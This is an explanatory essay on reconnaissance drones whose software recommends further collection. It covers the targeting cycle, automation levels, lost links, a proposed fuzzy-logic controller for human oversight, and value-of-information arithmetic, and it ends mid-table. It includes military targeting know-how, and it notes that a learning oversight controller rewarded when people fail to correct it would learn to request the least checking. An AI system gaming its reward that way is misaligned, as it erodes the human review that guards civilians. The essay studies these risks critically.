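# Drones that recommend further intelligence collection: dividing authority between machines and people in targeting

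## How a drone comes to ask for another look, and how targeting decisions are made

Armed forces use drones for *collection*, which means gathering information about a place, object or person with a sensor such as a camera. For most of the history of these aircraft, people watched the video, worked out what it showed and chose where to point the camera next. Software now does part of that work. It picks out a possible target in the images, estimates what it is and, in some systems, issues a *collection recommendation*, a proposal that a sensor gather more information before anyone decides about the target. Such software is a *decision-support system*, meaning that it analyses data and makes recommendations that a person may accept or reject.

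Decision-support systems are less regulated than weapons, partly because they do not fire anything. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover these systems, even though they shape the choice presented to a commander.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone is patrolling the edge of a town. Its software flags a vehicle beside a building as a probable rocket launcher and reports 70% confidence. The building blocks part of the view, so the software proposes that a second drone look from another angle. An operator at a ground station receives the proposal and must decide how to respond. This example and its numbers are invented.

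### What lies behind the message

The message usually starts with several sensors. The MQ-9 Reaper, the large American drone that has carried several of the systems described below, has a camera for visible and infrared light and a radar that builds up pictures from its echoes as the aircraft moves. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New DOD Contract Signals Immediate Need For Better UAV Sensors*, the radar searches a wide area through cloud, dust and smoke, and a radar contact gives the other sensors a place to look.

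Next, software searches each image for patches that resemble objects in its training pictures (detection) and gives each patch a label from a fixed list (classification). According to InternetUA's *Новий штучний інтелект для дронів відстежує до 16 цілей без допомоги оператора* (2026), the American firm Teledyne FLIR claims that its onboard system completes a processing cycle in about 10 milliseconds and follows up to 16 objects at once. The fixed list matters more than the speed, because the software cannot correctly label an object whose type is not on it. If the list contains only "launcher", "lorry" and "car", and the object beside the building is a well-drilling rig, the software will apply whichever of those labels fits best, perhaps with high confidence.

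The 70% in the message comes from a classifier, which typically gives every label a number and rescales the numbers so that they add up to one, say 0.70 for launcher, 0.25 for lorry and 0.05 for car. Only testing can show whether these scores can be treated as probabilities. Engineers call a 70% score *calibrated* if about 70 in every 100 vehicles that the software scores at 70% for launcher turn out to be launchers.

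Calibration does not travel well. Suppose the developers tested the software on pictures in which half the vehicles were launchers, and the scores came out calibrated. On that test set, a score of 70% means that the picture itself favours "launcher" by 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. Now take the software to a district where one such vehicle in twenty is a launcher. Before anyone looks, the odds are 1 to 19. The same picture raises them to 2.3 to 19, a probability of about 11%. The screen would still show 70%. (These figures are also invented, and the sum assumes that launchers and lorries look the same in both places.)

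The Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, which develops the core software for a Pentagon drone project called Smart Sensor, has proposed a partial remedy. Its June 2022 summary of interface research describes visits to pilots, sensor operators and image analysts, and introduces a "competency measure" that adds to the ordinary confidence score by reflecting how far the machine's training covered the task. This would at least warn an operator when that coverage is poor, but even if the 70% score is accurate, three in ten vehicles given that score are not launchers.

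Before anyone sends a message, the software may compare the detection with other sources, such as a radar track, an intercepted radio transmission or yesterday's satellite picture. Militaries call this *fusion*. Agreement between sources is useful evidence only to the extent that the sources are independent. If an analyst's note from the same morning is based on the same drone's video, it gives no reason to raise the 70%.

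The best sensor to use next depends on what is uncertain. Here the building blocks the view, so a sharper picture from the same spot would help little, but a view from the other side might resolve the doubt. But the second drone would have to leave whatever it was watching, and someone may shoot it down. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps activates first unmanned maintenance squadron* (2026) cites a CBS News report that the United States lost two dozen Reapers in the Iran war.

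The operator receives only a still or a short clip, a position, a label, a score and the proposal. The drone sends so little partly because its radio link has limited capacity. SRC, a non-profit company that builds onboard computers for drones, told FlightGlobal in 2020 that a drone that stores its data has to stop when the storage is full, while one that transmits everything clogs its link and delivers the pictures late.

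The other reason is a shortage of analysts' time. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018), which draws on conversations with over fifty military practitioners, reports that a single feed of drone video occupied at least three technicians and that analysts processed only 10 to 15% of the material. One person would have needed twenty-four years to watch the footage from 2008 alone. A fair comparison for the software is therefore military staff who viewed the videos as they came in but could turn only a small part of the material into intelligence. The worry is that once a force relies on the messages, nobody will look for what the software left out.

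### The targeting cycle and the people in it

A *targeting cycle* is the sequence in which a military sets aims, finds and checks possible targets, decides, attacks and assesses the result. NATO's version has six phases, which Ekelhof describes roughly as follows:

1. The commander turns political guidance into military objectives and sets limits, for example on harm to civilians.
2. Staff develop targets. They analyse how the enemy's forces and facilities work, check the intelligence on each candidate, test it against the law and the objectives, and rank what survives.
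3. Planners match each target with a means of affecting it, which need not be a weapon, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to air, land, sea or special forces.
5. The assigned unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out.
6. Assessors examine what the action achieved and whether it was lawful, and their findings go back into phase 1.

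The phases overlap in practice, and staff return to earlier ones when they learn something new. Phase 5 contains a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *Find* means detecting a possible target, and *fix* means establishing what and where it is. In the *target* step, staff choose a response and get approval for it. The message about the vehicle arrives between find and fix.

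The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates *deliberate* targeting, which normally plans 72 to 96 hours ahead and feeds a daily order to aircrews, from *dynamic* targeting, which deals with targets that appear after that order has gone out. The vehicle beside the building is a dynamic case. The commander's guidance may well cover launchers as a class, but no analyst, lawyer or planner has yet considered this vehicle, and they will have minutes to do work for which phase 2 allows weeks. The same doctrine warns of "blind target servicing", which can result when people caught up in the daily routine lose sight of the aims.

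Several people are now involved. The *operator* (on a Reaper, a pilot and a sensor operator) sees the message first and can usually adjust the camera. An *analyst* studies the clip alongside other intelligence and judges what the vehicle is. The second drone is assigned to another mission, so a *collection manager*, who weighs competing requests for sensors, decides whether this request justifies diverting it. If the vehicle begins to look like a real target, a *legal adviser* says whether an attack would be lawful and what precautions it would require. The *commander*, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the decision, decides whether to attack; the adviser does not.

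How far down authority is delegated depends on the kind of attack. Under the Air Force doctrine, the crew on a planned mission has authority to engage once the joint force commander has approved the mission. For unplanned missions, the joint force commander designates who is responsible, often by location or type of target. Anyone assessing a claim that "a human approved it" therefore needs to know who approved the attack and what information that person had.

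The word "target" can also mislead here. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, states that calling something a target does not mean that forces may lawfully attack it, and it requires a legal assessment before any engagement. It also lists five things that staff establish in basic target development: identification, location, function, significance and description. The drone's message covers location and description well and offers a tentative identification. It contains nothing about function or significance: whether anyone is using the vehicle, what the building is for, or what difference it would make if the vehicle were gone.

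### Where collection feeds back into identification

Those gaps lead staff to collect more intelligence at several points in the cycle. During phase 2, staff *vet* each target, which means checking that the intelligence behind it is correct and that the object still does what they think it does. Ekelhof stresses that this work never finishes, because the facts change. Insurgents may use a hospital as a command post and leave a week later, and local people then return to the building. At the coordination board, the commander hears from the legal adviser, the chief targeting officer and others, and can approve a target, reject it or *suspend* it, for instance because there is too little intelligence. Even the list of approved targets can include recommendations for further collection.

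In dynamic targeting, further intelligence collection happens in the fix step. Before an attack, a force's own rules require a certain degree of certainty about what the target is, which militaries call *positive identification*. Italy placed positive identification in this step in its reservation to an earlier edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016). The second drone's pictures would be used for this identification. They might show launch tubes, in which case the crew starts tracking the vehicle and the analyst starts on the building. They might instead show a drilling rig, or only a tarpaulin, which would leave the vehicle's identity about as uncertain as before.

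A force can collect intelligence for a long time before it has a target. In an example from the Air Force doctrine, a force watches a fixed building but does not treat it as a target until some critical person, group or piece of equipment arrives. According to the doctrine, targeting and assessment together account for most of the intelligence collection a joint force must carry out. Ekelhof quotes an estimate that 85 to 90% of targeting is intelligence work. The exact figure is hard to check, but it supports her main argument that people exercise control over an attack at many points before anyone releases a weapon, and that software that selects which data people see may influence the outcome as much as software used close to the moment of firing.

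### Drones that look again without asking

Two phrases describe a person's role in supervising an automatic system. With a *human in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves, while with a *human on the loop*, it acts on its own and a person can stop it. Engineers also use finer scales of automation. Each phrase applies to a single decision, and one aircraft makes many. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker of the US Air Force wanted pilots to move "on the loop" and supervise a fleet of largely autonomous small drones instead of flying one aircraft each. A human would still decide on air strikes.

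Redirecting a camera is the easiest decision to hand over to a drone. If the drone in the invented case simply zoomed in on the vehicle, it would take a few seconds and perhaps miss something elsewhere. The Agile Condor pod redirects sensors in this way. The US Air Force Research Laboratory began the project in 2016, according to Munoz (2020). SRC built the pod, which hangs under the aircraft and holds a powerful computer. SRC calls the process "detect-and-notify". The drone first searches with only the sensors best suited to a large area. When it detects a point of interest, it switches on a specialised sensor, such as a camera, to collect more data, and only then notifies the operators for review.

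General Atomics, the maker of the Reaper, flew the pod on an MQ-9 in North Dakota in 2020. The company's release, *GA-ASI Successfully Demonstrates High-Powered Computing at the Edge* (2020), claims that the system can detect, identify and track objects on its own and nominate them as targets, but gives no rate of false alarms or missed objects. FlightGlobal described an SRC promotional video that went further. In it, the system spots a man on a rooftop with a rocket-propelled grenade and uses facial recognition to identify him as an enemy combatant, after which a commander sends a convoy by a safer road. A face match can at best establish who someone is. Whether that person is a combatant is a legal judgement, which the message in the video presents as already made.

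After the flight, Agile Condor was due for a year of classified testing, according to Defense Daily's *Agile Condor Pod to Go Through Classified Testing Over Next Year*. More has been published about Smart Sensor, a Pentagon project with similar aims. Its software "Brain" controls several sensors, draws inferences and reports what it observes without analysts on the ground, according to CDAO (2022), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Air Force test crews flew it for four weeks in the spring of 2022, and the project met "most of" its technical objectives. The former head of the Pentagon's AI centre said in the same release that this was not yet an operational test.

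Since then the system has come closer to regular use. DefenseMirror's *GA-ASI Wins $95M for Smart Sensor ISR Prototype Development* reports a 90-day deployment for the US Indo-Pacific Command, followed by a further development contract that ran to March 2026. In the spring of 2025 a Marine Corps officer said that the Corps would field a smart sensor system on its Reapers in the last quarter of that year. In DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps to receive new smart sensor system for MQ-9 Reaper drones* (2025), the officer described how an operator working by hand finds something, gets progressively closer, refines the picture and identifies the object. The software is meant to do those steps so that the operator can develop a track and pass it on.

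The Air Force Research Laboratory is also developing Resolute Sentry, a project that combines data from different sources into one picture and replans a drone's mission "in seconds rather than minutes", as the programme manager told Osborn (2025). Osborn describes drones that retask themselves without human intervention, while a person makes decisions on lethal force. As of October 2025 the project was in laboratory development, and the speed was the programme's own claim.

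### Drones that ask, recommend or attack

Sending a second aircraft takes more resources than turning a camera, and designers more often keep a person in the loop for that decision. The closest real match to the invented case is a demonstration General Atomics (2026) carried out in March 2026 with an unmanned jet in California and an operator in Virginia. Sensors on the ground and in space detected an object beyond the jet's view. The company's software alerted the operator and recommended a surveillance mission to track it better. The jet set off after the operator confirmed. When a new threat appeared on the way, the onboard software chose another route, weighing risk to the aircraft against risk to the mission according to the operator's stated intent. The jet then finished the mission and returned without further input. The operator therefore approved the mission but took no active part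 in deciding how much danger to accept on the way. This description relies on the company's account of its own demonstration, which does not include how often the software recommends unnecessary missions.

A drone that recommends a target, with a message such as "This is a launcher; consider attacking it," invites a person to settle what the vehicle is, and wrongly approving the recommendation can kill people. A request for another look leaves the vehicle's status open, and wrongly approving it wastes flying time and perhaps loses an aircraft. General Atomics claims that its Agile Condor pod also nominates targets, which shows how easily one system can do both. The difference can be just the wording on a screen. If the message in the invented case had left out the proposal for a second drone, the same label and the same 70% would have read as a target recommendation, and the operator would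 have been more exposed to *automation bias*, relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants.

Attack is a further, separate step, and the person's role in it also varies. In General Atomics' *Latest GA Autonomous Jet Demo Features Live Air-to-Air Engagement Capability*, an operator sent one real and three simulated aircraft to investigate several objects, identified them as threats and ordered the engagement. After that single order, the aircraft manoeuvred, simulated the missile launches and assessed the damage with no more human input. Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone went further in September 2026, choosing its own target and bombing it. The drone's software relied on a map that a human had drawn, so people still had a say in where it could find a target.

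## Dividing the decisions between the drone and the people

Whoever drew the Swedish drone's map took one decision well before the flight and left others to the software. The invented patrol at the edge of the town involves at least eight separate decisions:

1. *Where to look.* The drone is watching this edge of the town and not the road to the north.
2. *What counts as suspicious.* The software flags vehicles that resemble launchers. Another force might also flag lorries that move at night, or men digging.
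3. *Whether to look again.* The building hides part of the vehicle, and the first picture may or may not be enough.
4. *With which sensor.* The drone could use its own radar, move its camera to a new angle or call for the second drone.
5. *When to stop looking.* If the second view shows only a tarpaulin, the software could propose a third and a fourth.
6. *What to tell whom.* The clip could go to the operator alone or also to an artillery unit, with or without the other vehicles that the software examined and dismissed.
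7. *Whether the vehicle is a lawful target.*
8. *Whether to attack it.*

Public argument is mostly about the last two. The first six determine what the people who take the last two will know.

Staff may not notice the second decision, because developers made much of it when they chose the training pictures. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl discusses software that picks out threats by how people walk. If the training data left out people with disabilities, the software may flag a civilian on crutches as a possible threat, and an officer who already expects trouble in that street is unlikely to catch the mistake.

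### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale for dividing work between a person and a computer comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They were writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, which posed a similar problem: a distant machine with sensors searches for objects while a person supervises. In the wording that later writers mostly use, the levels run roughly as follows:

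1. The person does everything, without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
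10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

A human is in the loop at level 5 or below, and on the loop at level 6 and also at level 7 if the person can interrupt what the machine has begun. At level 8 and above, the person may not know that the machine has begun anything, and so may not know to interrupt it.

A drone may turn its own camera without asking but need approval to summon a second aircraft, so a single level of automation cannot describe it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set a separate level for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. They judge a proposed level first by how it affects the person's performance, then by factors such as how reliable the automation is and how serious a bad outcome would be. They also warn that automation changes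 people's work as well as taking some of it away. An operator who used to search the video now assesses proposals and gets less practice at searching.

A paper on the STS Roundtable site argues that a single ladder of levels can represent only cases where more automation means less human control, and that even the four-stage version treats full automation as the goal. It also recalls the surprise of Sheridan, one of the scale's inventors, in 2000 at how seriously people had taken the levels. The first criticism applies well to drones. Software that holds the camera steady on a moving vehicle adds automation and gives the operator more control over what he or she sees. The numbers below are shorthand for comparing arrangements, and a higher number does not mean a better arrangement.

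A second look gives the commander information, but for the collection manager it is a separate decision that involves gathering facts, weighing options and diverting an aircraft. The table sorts each decision by what the software is doing at that moment. The levels are one defensible choice for the invented patrol, and a force facing different risks could justify others.

| Decision | Stage | Level | How the work divides |
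|---|---|---|---|
| Where to look | Acquiring | 7 | The drone searches inside an area that staff have drawn, and reports where it went. |
| What counts as suspicious | Analysing | 1 for the criteria, 7 for applying them | Staff write the list and its exclusions before the flight. The software compares images with it. |
| Whether to look again | Choosing | 7 for the drone's own camera, 5 for a second drone | Turning a camera costs seconds. Diverting an aircraft needs approval. |
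| With which sensor | Choosing | 7 for its own, 3 for others | The software gives the collection manager a few options and what each would leave unwatched. |
| When to stop looking | Choosing | 6 | The software announces that it is moving on, and the operator can hold it there. |
| What to tell whom | Acting | 7 | Every flag goes to the operator, and the software logs what it dismissed. A person decides who else receives it. |
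| Whether the vehicle is a lawful target | Analysing and choosing | 1 | The legal adviser advises and the commander decides, with the pictures as evidence. |
| Whether to attack | Choosing and acting | 1 | The commander or a delegate decides. The reconnaissance software offers no options. |

The sixth row is the easiest to get wrong. Typical detection software sends a message when a score passes some threshold and drops everything below it. For each vehicle it drops, the system is working at level 9, even if the operator believes they are in the loop. Keeping a log does not fix this unless someone reads it.

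Some experimental evidence supports leaving the last row with a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots performed a task under different degrees of automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the paper concludes that they should keep control of the final release. But response time measures alertness, and it does not show whether a pilot would have noticed that the computer had identified the wrong object, which is the error that matters most for the vehicle beside the building.

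### Four settings for collection

A force can give a drone more or less freedom to look. Suppose the invented drone patrols the district from the earlier example for ten hours and flags 60 vehicles at 70%, and each closer look takes three minutes. A score of 70% in that district means an 11% chance of a launcher, so six or seven of the 60 are launchers. The other 50 or more are presumably mostly civilian vehicles.

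If the drone *looks freely*, it spends three of its ten hours on closer looks and takes none of the operator's time. It also points a camera more than fifty times at people who have nothing to do with the war, their homes and their visitors. They do not know why, and the pictures may stay on file. The drone may fly closer to a threat than its owners would have liked. An enemy can also exploit its habits. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, predicts that once AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. Here, a few plywood launchers would be enough to draw the drone to the wrong side of town.

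A drone that *looks within set bounds* has the same freedom, but within limits that people set beforehand: an area, a number of looks per hour, a time on any one object, a distance from known air defences, and places to leave alone, such as a school yard. With a limit of four looks an hour, the drone can make at most 40 looks, which take two hours, and at least 20 flagged vehicles go unexamined. The weakness is that staff have to foresee what the bounds should be. If the drone uses its four looks in the first quarter of every hour, it cannot take a closer look at anything until the next hour, so somebody should check how often it reaches the limit.

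When the drone *asks first*, the operator answers 60 requests. At a minute each, that takes an hour, and some vehicles will have driven off before the operator answers. Asking first protects the townspeople's privacy only if the operator refuses some requests, though people tend to regard it as the cautious setting. If the operator approves all 60, the result is the same as in the first setting, but with a delay. Asking makes much more sense for the second drone, because the collection manager knows that it is watching over a convoy, for example, and the first drone's software may not have that information.

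A drone that *only reports* keeps to its planned route and sends what it happens to see. It adds no surveillance, runs no extra risk and takes no sensor from anyone else. The people who receive the report must make do with the first picture or redirect a camera themselves. This does the town little harm if the force holds its fire whenever it is unsure. But if the force is inclined to attack on thin evidence, it may strike something that another look might have shown to be a drilling rig. The townspeople may therefore bear both the intrusion of an extra look and the danger of going without one.

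For this patrol, it makes sense to let the drone control its own camera within set limits, but to have it ask a person before using the second aircraft. Whether a particular look is worth taking is a separate calculation.

### When the link drops

All of this assumes that the operator can answer. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which argues for discussing military AI systems one kind at a time, lists loss of contact with human operators among the circumstances in which AI might take over the last stage of targeting. A reconnaissance drone raises a milder version of the same problem. At level 5, a lost link is harmless in one respect, because the software does nothing without approval. At level 6, the software waits for a veto and proceeds if none arrives, even if the operator has tried to send one. Losing the link therefore makes a system with a human on the loop fully autonomous without anyone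 deciding that it should be.

A workable rule is that when the drone loses its link, it loses every permission that depends on a live answer but keeps those that rest on preset limits until a fixed time runs out. The invented drone could keep searching its area, turn its own camera, store the pictures, avoid danger and fly home. It could not extend its area, treat silence as consent, or promote the vehicle from "probable launcher" to approved target. Sari (2026) supports a similar division with a legal argument about autonomous weapons. He holds that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object selected, so nobody can fully meet it when switching the weapon on. In this example, nobody could have verified the vehicle when the drone took off, because nobody had seen it yet.

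The rule has a drawback, because an enemy may have cut the link deliberately. If the drone flew straight home whenever it lost contact, an enemy could easily end surveillance by jamming the link, and if it gained more authority instead, jamming could remove human supervision. Allowing the drone only to keep watching limits both problems, at least until its storage fills.

A weak link may carry the label and the score but not the video, so the operator should be able to see that the video is missing before approving anything. When the link returns after a forty-minute outage, the stored messages describe the street as it was up to forty minutes earlier. Each message needs its own timestamp, and old requests should expire so that a tired operator cannot approve them from the queue.

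### Letting software decide how much people check

The table fixes the levels in advance. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose letting software set them for each target. They consider a large war with thousands of targets a day, in which AI could produce detections far faster than analysts could re-inspect them. Detections would wait in a queue while the enemy's launchers kept firing. To prevent this, they propose a controller that decides which stages of the process a person must verify.

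The controller takes two inputs, the classifier's confidence and the commander's tolerance of risk, each from 0 to 100. The commander sets the risk tolerance with a knob. Each input can be low, moderate or high, and the controller applies nine rules, one for each combination. Human involvement is greatest when both inputs are low and least when both are high. The logic is "fuzzy", meaning that a number can belong partly to two categories, so human involvement changes gradually instead of, say, dropping from a full check at 74 to none at 75.

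In the paper's example, tolerance is 33, which counts as half low and half moderate, and confidence is 66, which counts as half moderate and half high. Four pairings of tolerance and confidence therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each pairing has a rule that sets the level of human involvement, valued at 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. The controller takes the weighted average of these values. Below 0.25 the target gets minimum involvement, above 0.75 it gets maximum, and otherwise it gets moderate. In this example the result is moderate under any set of rules that gives moderate involvement for two moderate inputs and never increases involvement when confidence or tolerance goes up.

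Under maximum oversight, a person verifies the output of every stage. Under moderate oversight, the software proceeds on its own unless its confidence or its estimate of the risk of unintended harm fails to meet a strict threshold. Under minimum oversight, the software does everything up to the last stage, including choosing the weapon. In all three cases, a person gives the final authorisation.

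The proposal has merits. Its rules are explicit, so a lawyer or an auditor can read them before anyone uses the system. It also lets analysts spend their time on doubtful detections. Under the alternative, an analyst with a thousand detections in the queue may only glance at each one.

The controller can assign minimum oversight even when the confidence score is wrong. In the invented example, the vehicle's score is 70, and the commander has turned the knob to 90 because a nearby unit is in danger of being overrun. Lowrance and colleagues suggest elsewhere that a confidence of 80 might count as 85% high. A straight line through that point and their earlier one makes 70 count as 60% high and 40% moderate, and 90 as entirely high. With high tolerance, the rule for high confidence contributes 0.6 × 0 = 0, and the rule for moderate confidence contributes at most 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The total is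 under 0.25, so the vehicle gets minimum oversight, and nobody checks what it is until the final authorisation.

In this district, though, the true probability is 11%. If the controller had received 11 instead of 70, it would have treated confidence as low. Rules that weigh the two inputs evenly would then give 0.5, which is moderate oversight, and a person would have to inspect the picture because 11% is below any strict threshold. That inspection would have exposed the bad score, but with a score of 70 it isn't required.

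A general weakness of using confidence scores to decide what people review is that the software's confident errors are not sent to them. A drilling rig, which is not on the software's list of labels, might be given a wrong label with a score of 95. Such errors also come in batches, because a new district or season affects every picture at once. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge this cause, giving the example of a classifier trained on summer pictures of exposed targets and then used on half-hidden ones in winter. They recommend retraining it on new examples, but that helps only after somebody has noticed the problem.

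Their design accepts further inputs, and at least one should come from outside the classifier, such as how common launchers are in the district or how well the training covered such scenes. A force could also send a random share of all detections for full checking, regardless of score. Suppose that share is one in twenty and the checkers never err. In the invented district, 89% of detections are wrong, so on average the first exposed error would be about the twenty-second vehicle. By then, nearly twenty wrong detections would have reached the final stage. Random checks are therefore a good way to find out that the software has stopped working, but they do little to protect people standing beside the first few vehicles. They also don't reveal what the classifier missed, so the authors recommend that analysts search some raw imagery without any cue from the AI.

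The controller had not yet been tested, and the paper lists experiments as future work. It also suggests that a learning system might one day replace the written rules, and be rewarded or penalized depending on whether people had to correct its past decisions. That looks like a mistake, because when a busy officer lets an error through, the system gets the same reward as for a correct decision. It would therefore learn to ask for the least checking from the people who check least.

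### Does the last word keep authority human?

Lowrance and colleagues accept fewer early checks largely because a targeting officer makes the final decision. Defenders of Israel's military use of AI reason similarly. According to an article in the legal journal *Justice*, the software is used only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase. Other people later corroborate the intelligence, and legal advisers review both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. On this view, a machine's recommendation is only an input, and people at later stages will find out if it is bad.

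Rosen and Anderson-Samways reply that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Their own illustration shows how. An analyst has asked the software for ways to strike a target. The target prepares to move, so the analyst asks for a plan that uses only the aircraft already overhead. The software returns one that uses a munition with a larger blast radius, along with a new estimate of harm to civilians. An officer, a commander and a lawyer then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. They are exercising judgment, and nobody has hidden anything from them. But the screen doesn't show the option of following the target's vehicle until it has left the built-up area, so they will consider it only if one of them thinks of it.

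Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine the reported Israeli use of such software since October 2023 and conclude that it is increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. Much of the apparent contradiction with *Justice* may come from a difference over what "early" implies. In NATO's cycle, targets are selected and nominated in phase 2, long before any mission, so software confined to the early stages could still do much of the selecting.

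A third term is *nominal control*. Bode (2026) uses it for people who appear to perform legal and safety functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. A joint submission to the United Nations, available from the Asser Institute, goes further, calling human control over the output of decision-support systems "frequently superficial". Dorsey, Bo and Bode are three of its four authors, so these texts represent one school of thought rather than several independent findings. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, argue more cautiously that with a decision-support system, a false identification does harm only if people act on it, but that over-reliance *can* turn those people into passive approvers.

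The obvious objection is that commanders have always relied on information that other people selected. An analyst who picks three photographs out of three hundred also shapes the decision, but we still say the commander made it. Ekelhof allows that new technology might even increase human control by giving people a better understanding of the situation.

This objection refutes the strongest version of the critics' claim, but not a narrower one. A commander can ask the analyst what else was in the street, and the analyst may remember. Software can supply that answer only if its designers made it save the detections it rejected. A gap in a classifier's list of labels also affects every drone that carries the classifier, while an analyst's blind spot affects only that analyst's work.

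Two officers could have identical authority over the hypothetical vehicle but receive different information. The first sees a tightly cropped picture, the label "launcher" and the figure 70%. The second also learns that the building hides half the vehicle, that launchers are rare in this district, that the software has no label for drilling rigs and that nobody has yet taken the second look. Although both officers can make the final decision, the first has little information on which to base it.

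So the final decision keeps authority with people to the extent that whoever makes it can reach evidence the software did not select. The argument in *Justice* is sound if the people who corroborate a target use other sources rather than going back to the same video. In line with this, Bode recommends letting users check outputs against other data and intelligence, giving them a way to raise challenges with the people who built the system, and recording doubts so that they reach people higher in the chain of command.

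Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, are more optimistic about the human role, on economic grounds. When something becomes easier to produce, the things people use with it become more valuable. Machine learning makes prediction easier to produce, but prediction is of little use without good data and clear judgment about what matters. If a drone can label ten thousand vehicles a day, knowing which ones matter becomes more valuable. In the Brookings version of the argument, machines can replace people where a problem is well defined and data are plentiful, which is rare in war. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect a greater need for people to decide which data to collect, which predictions to make and which decisions to take, and they expect even junior staff to need some grasp of local politics.

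The first item on that list, deciding which data to collect, is awkward because collection recommendations help to automate it. The courses of action in the example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways also go beyond prediction, since they are proposals about what to do. The software therefore does some of the work that Goldfarb and Lindsay reserved for people, but not all of it, because no quantity of images will establish how much surveillance a town should have to put up with.

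The more serious reply is that a thing can become more valuable without anyone supplying more of it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, does not mention Goldfarb and Lindsay, but her argument bears on theirs. She thinks putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, because people rely on the machine instead of thinking for themselves. Sometimes the person should not intervene. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick, since the flight computer holds the right angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible throughout. A launch is the same well-understood problem every time, unlike surveillance of a town, so the comparison supports automating the camera's movements much better than it supports automating the identification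 of the vehicle.

Goldfarb and Lindsay partly concede the point about supply when they warn that good data and clear judgment may be missing in war. In an invented example, an officer reviews ten flagged vehicles an hour, spending six minutes on each. Better software raises the number to 120, so the officer's judgment matters to twelve times as many vehicles, but each gets only thirty seconds. A force could respond by training eleven more officers or by having the software flag less. If it does neither, better prediction will have made judgment both more valuable and scarcer.

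## Working out whether another look is worth its cost

A second drone needs time to arrive, leaves something else unwatched and may not come back. The operator has to weigh these drawbacks against a better chance of being right about the vehicle beside the building. To do so, the operator can use *Bayes' rule*, which gives the new probability after a look, and the *value of information*, which estimates how much a look would be worth before anyone takes it. All the figures below for the vehicle are again invented.

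### From 70% to 95%

Suppose the 70% on the operator's screen is calibrated, meaning that out of every 100 vehicles with this score, 70 are military and 30 are civilian. The second drone reports "military" for 90% of military vehicles and 10% of civilian ones.

If it looked at all 100, it would report "military" for 63 of the 70 military vehicles and for 3 of the 30 civilian ones. A report of "military" is therefore right 63 times out of 66, or about 95% of the time. The other 34 vehicles get a report of "civilian", and 7 of them (21%) are military all the same. Bayes' rule is this count written as a formula, in which the vertical bar means "given":

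P(military | report) = P(report | military) × P(military) ÷ P(report)

For a report of "military", that is 0.9 × 0.7 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.95.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that the vehicle is military start at 7 to 3. A military vehicle is nine times as likely as a civilian one to be reported as military (90% against 10%), so the report multiplies the odds by nine, to 63 to 3, or about 95%. The starting odds matter just as much. In the district where a score of 70% meant an 11% chance of a launcher, the same report would raise the probability to only about 53%.

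### What the look is worth

*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of the value of information back at least to Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. It lists Ronald Howard, who published his version in 1966, among those who developed it. Intelligence agencies had a practical interest in the question. In *A Value for Information*, a declassified CIA paper, Oldham asked whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet ballistic missiles or of the interceptors meant to stop them. The answer affected which collection systems to buy and how to use them.

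The value of information is how much the expected loss of a decision falls if someone makes one more observation first. To calculate it, somebody has to put a number on each kind of mistake. Let a missed military vehicle cost 1, a wrongful strike cost 10 and a correct decision cost nothing. (This assumes that the force may lawfully attack any military vehicle, which is not always true.)

Without a second look, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 from striking and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from holding fire, so the force should hold fire. With the look, it should strike if the report is "military" and hold fire if the report is "civilian". Out of 100 such cases, it would wrongly strike 3 civilian vehicles, a loss of 30, and miss 7 military ones, a loss of 7. The expected loss is then 37 / 100 = 0.37 per case. The look therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.33, about a third of the loss from missing a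 military vehicle. The force should send the second drone if diverting it would cause a smaller loss than that.

The answer depends heavily on the cost of a wrongful strike:

| Cost of a wrongful strike | Best choice without the look | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Value of the look | Wrongful strikes per 100 cases, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Strike | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 30 and 3 |
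| 10 | Hold fire | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0 and 3 |
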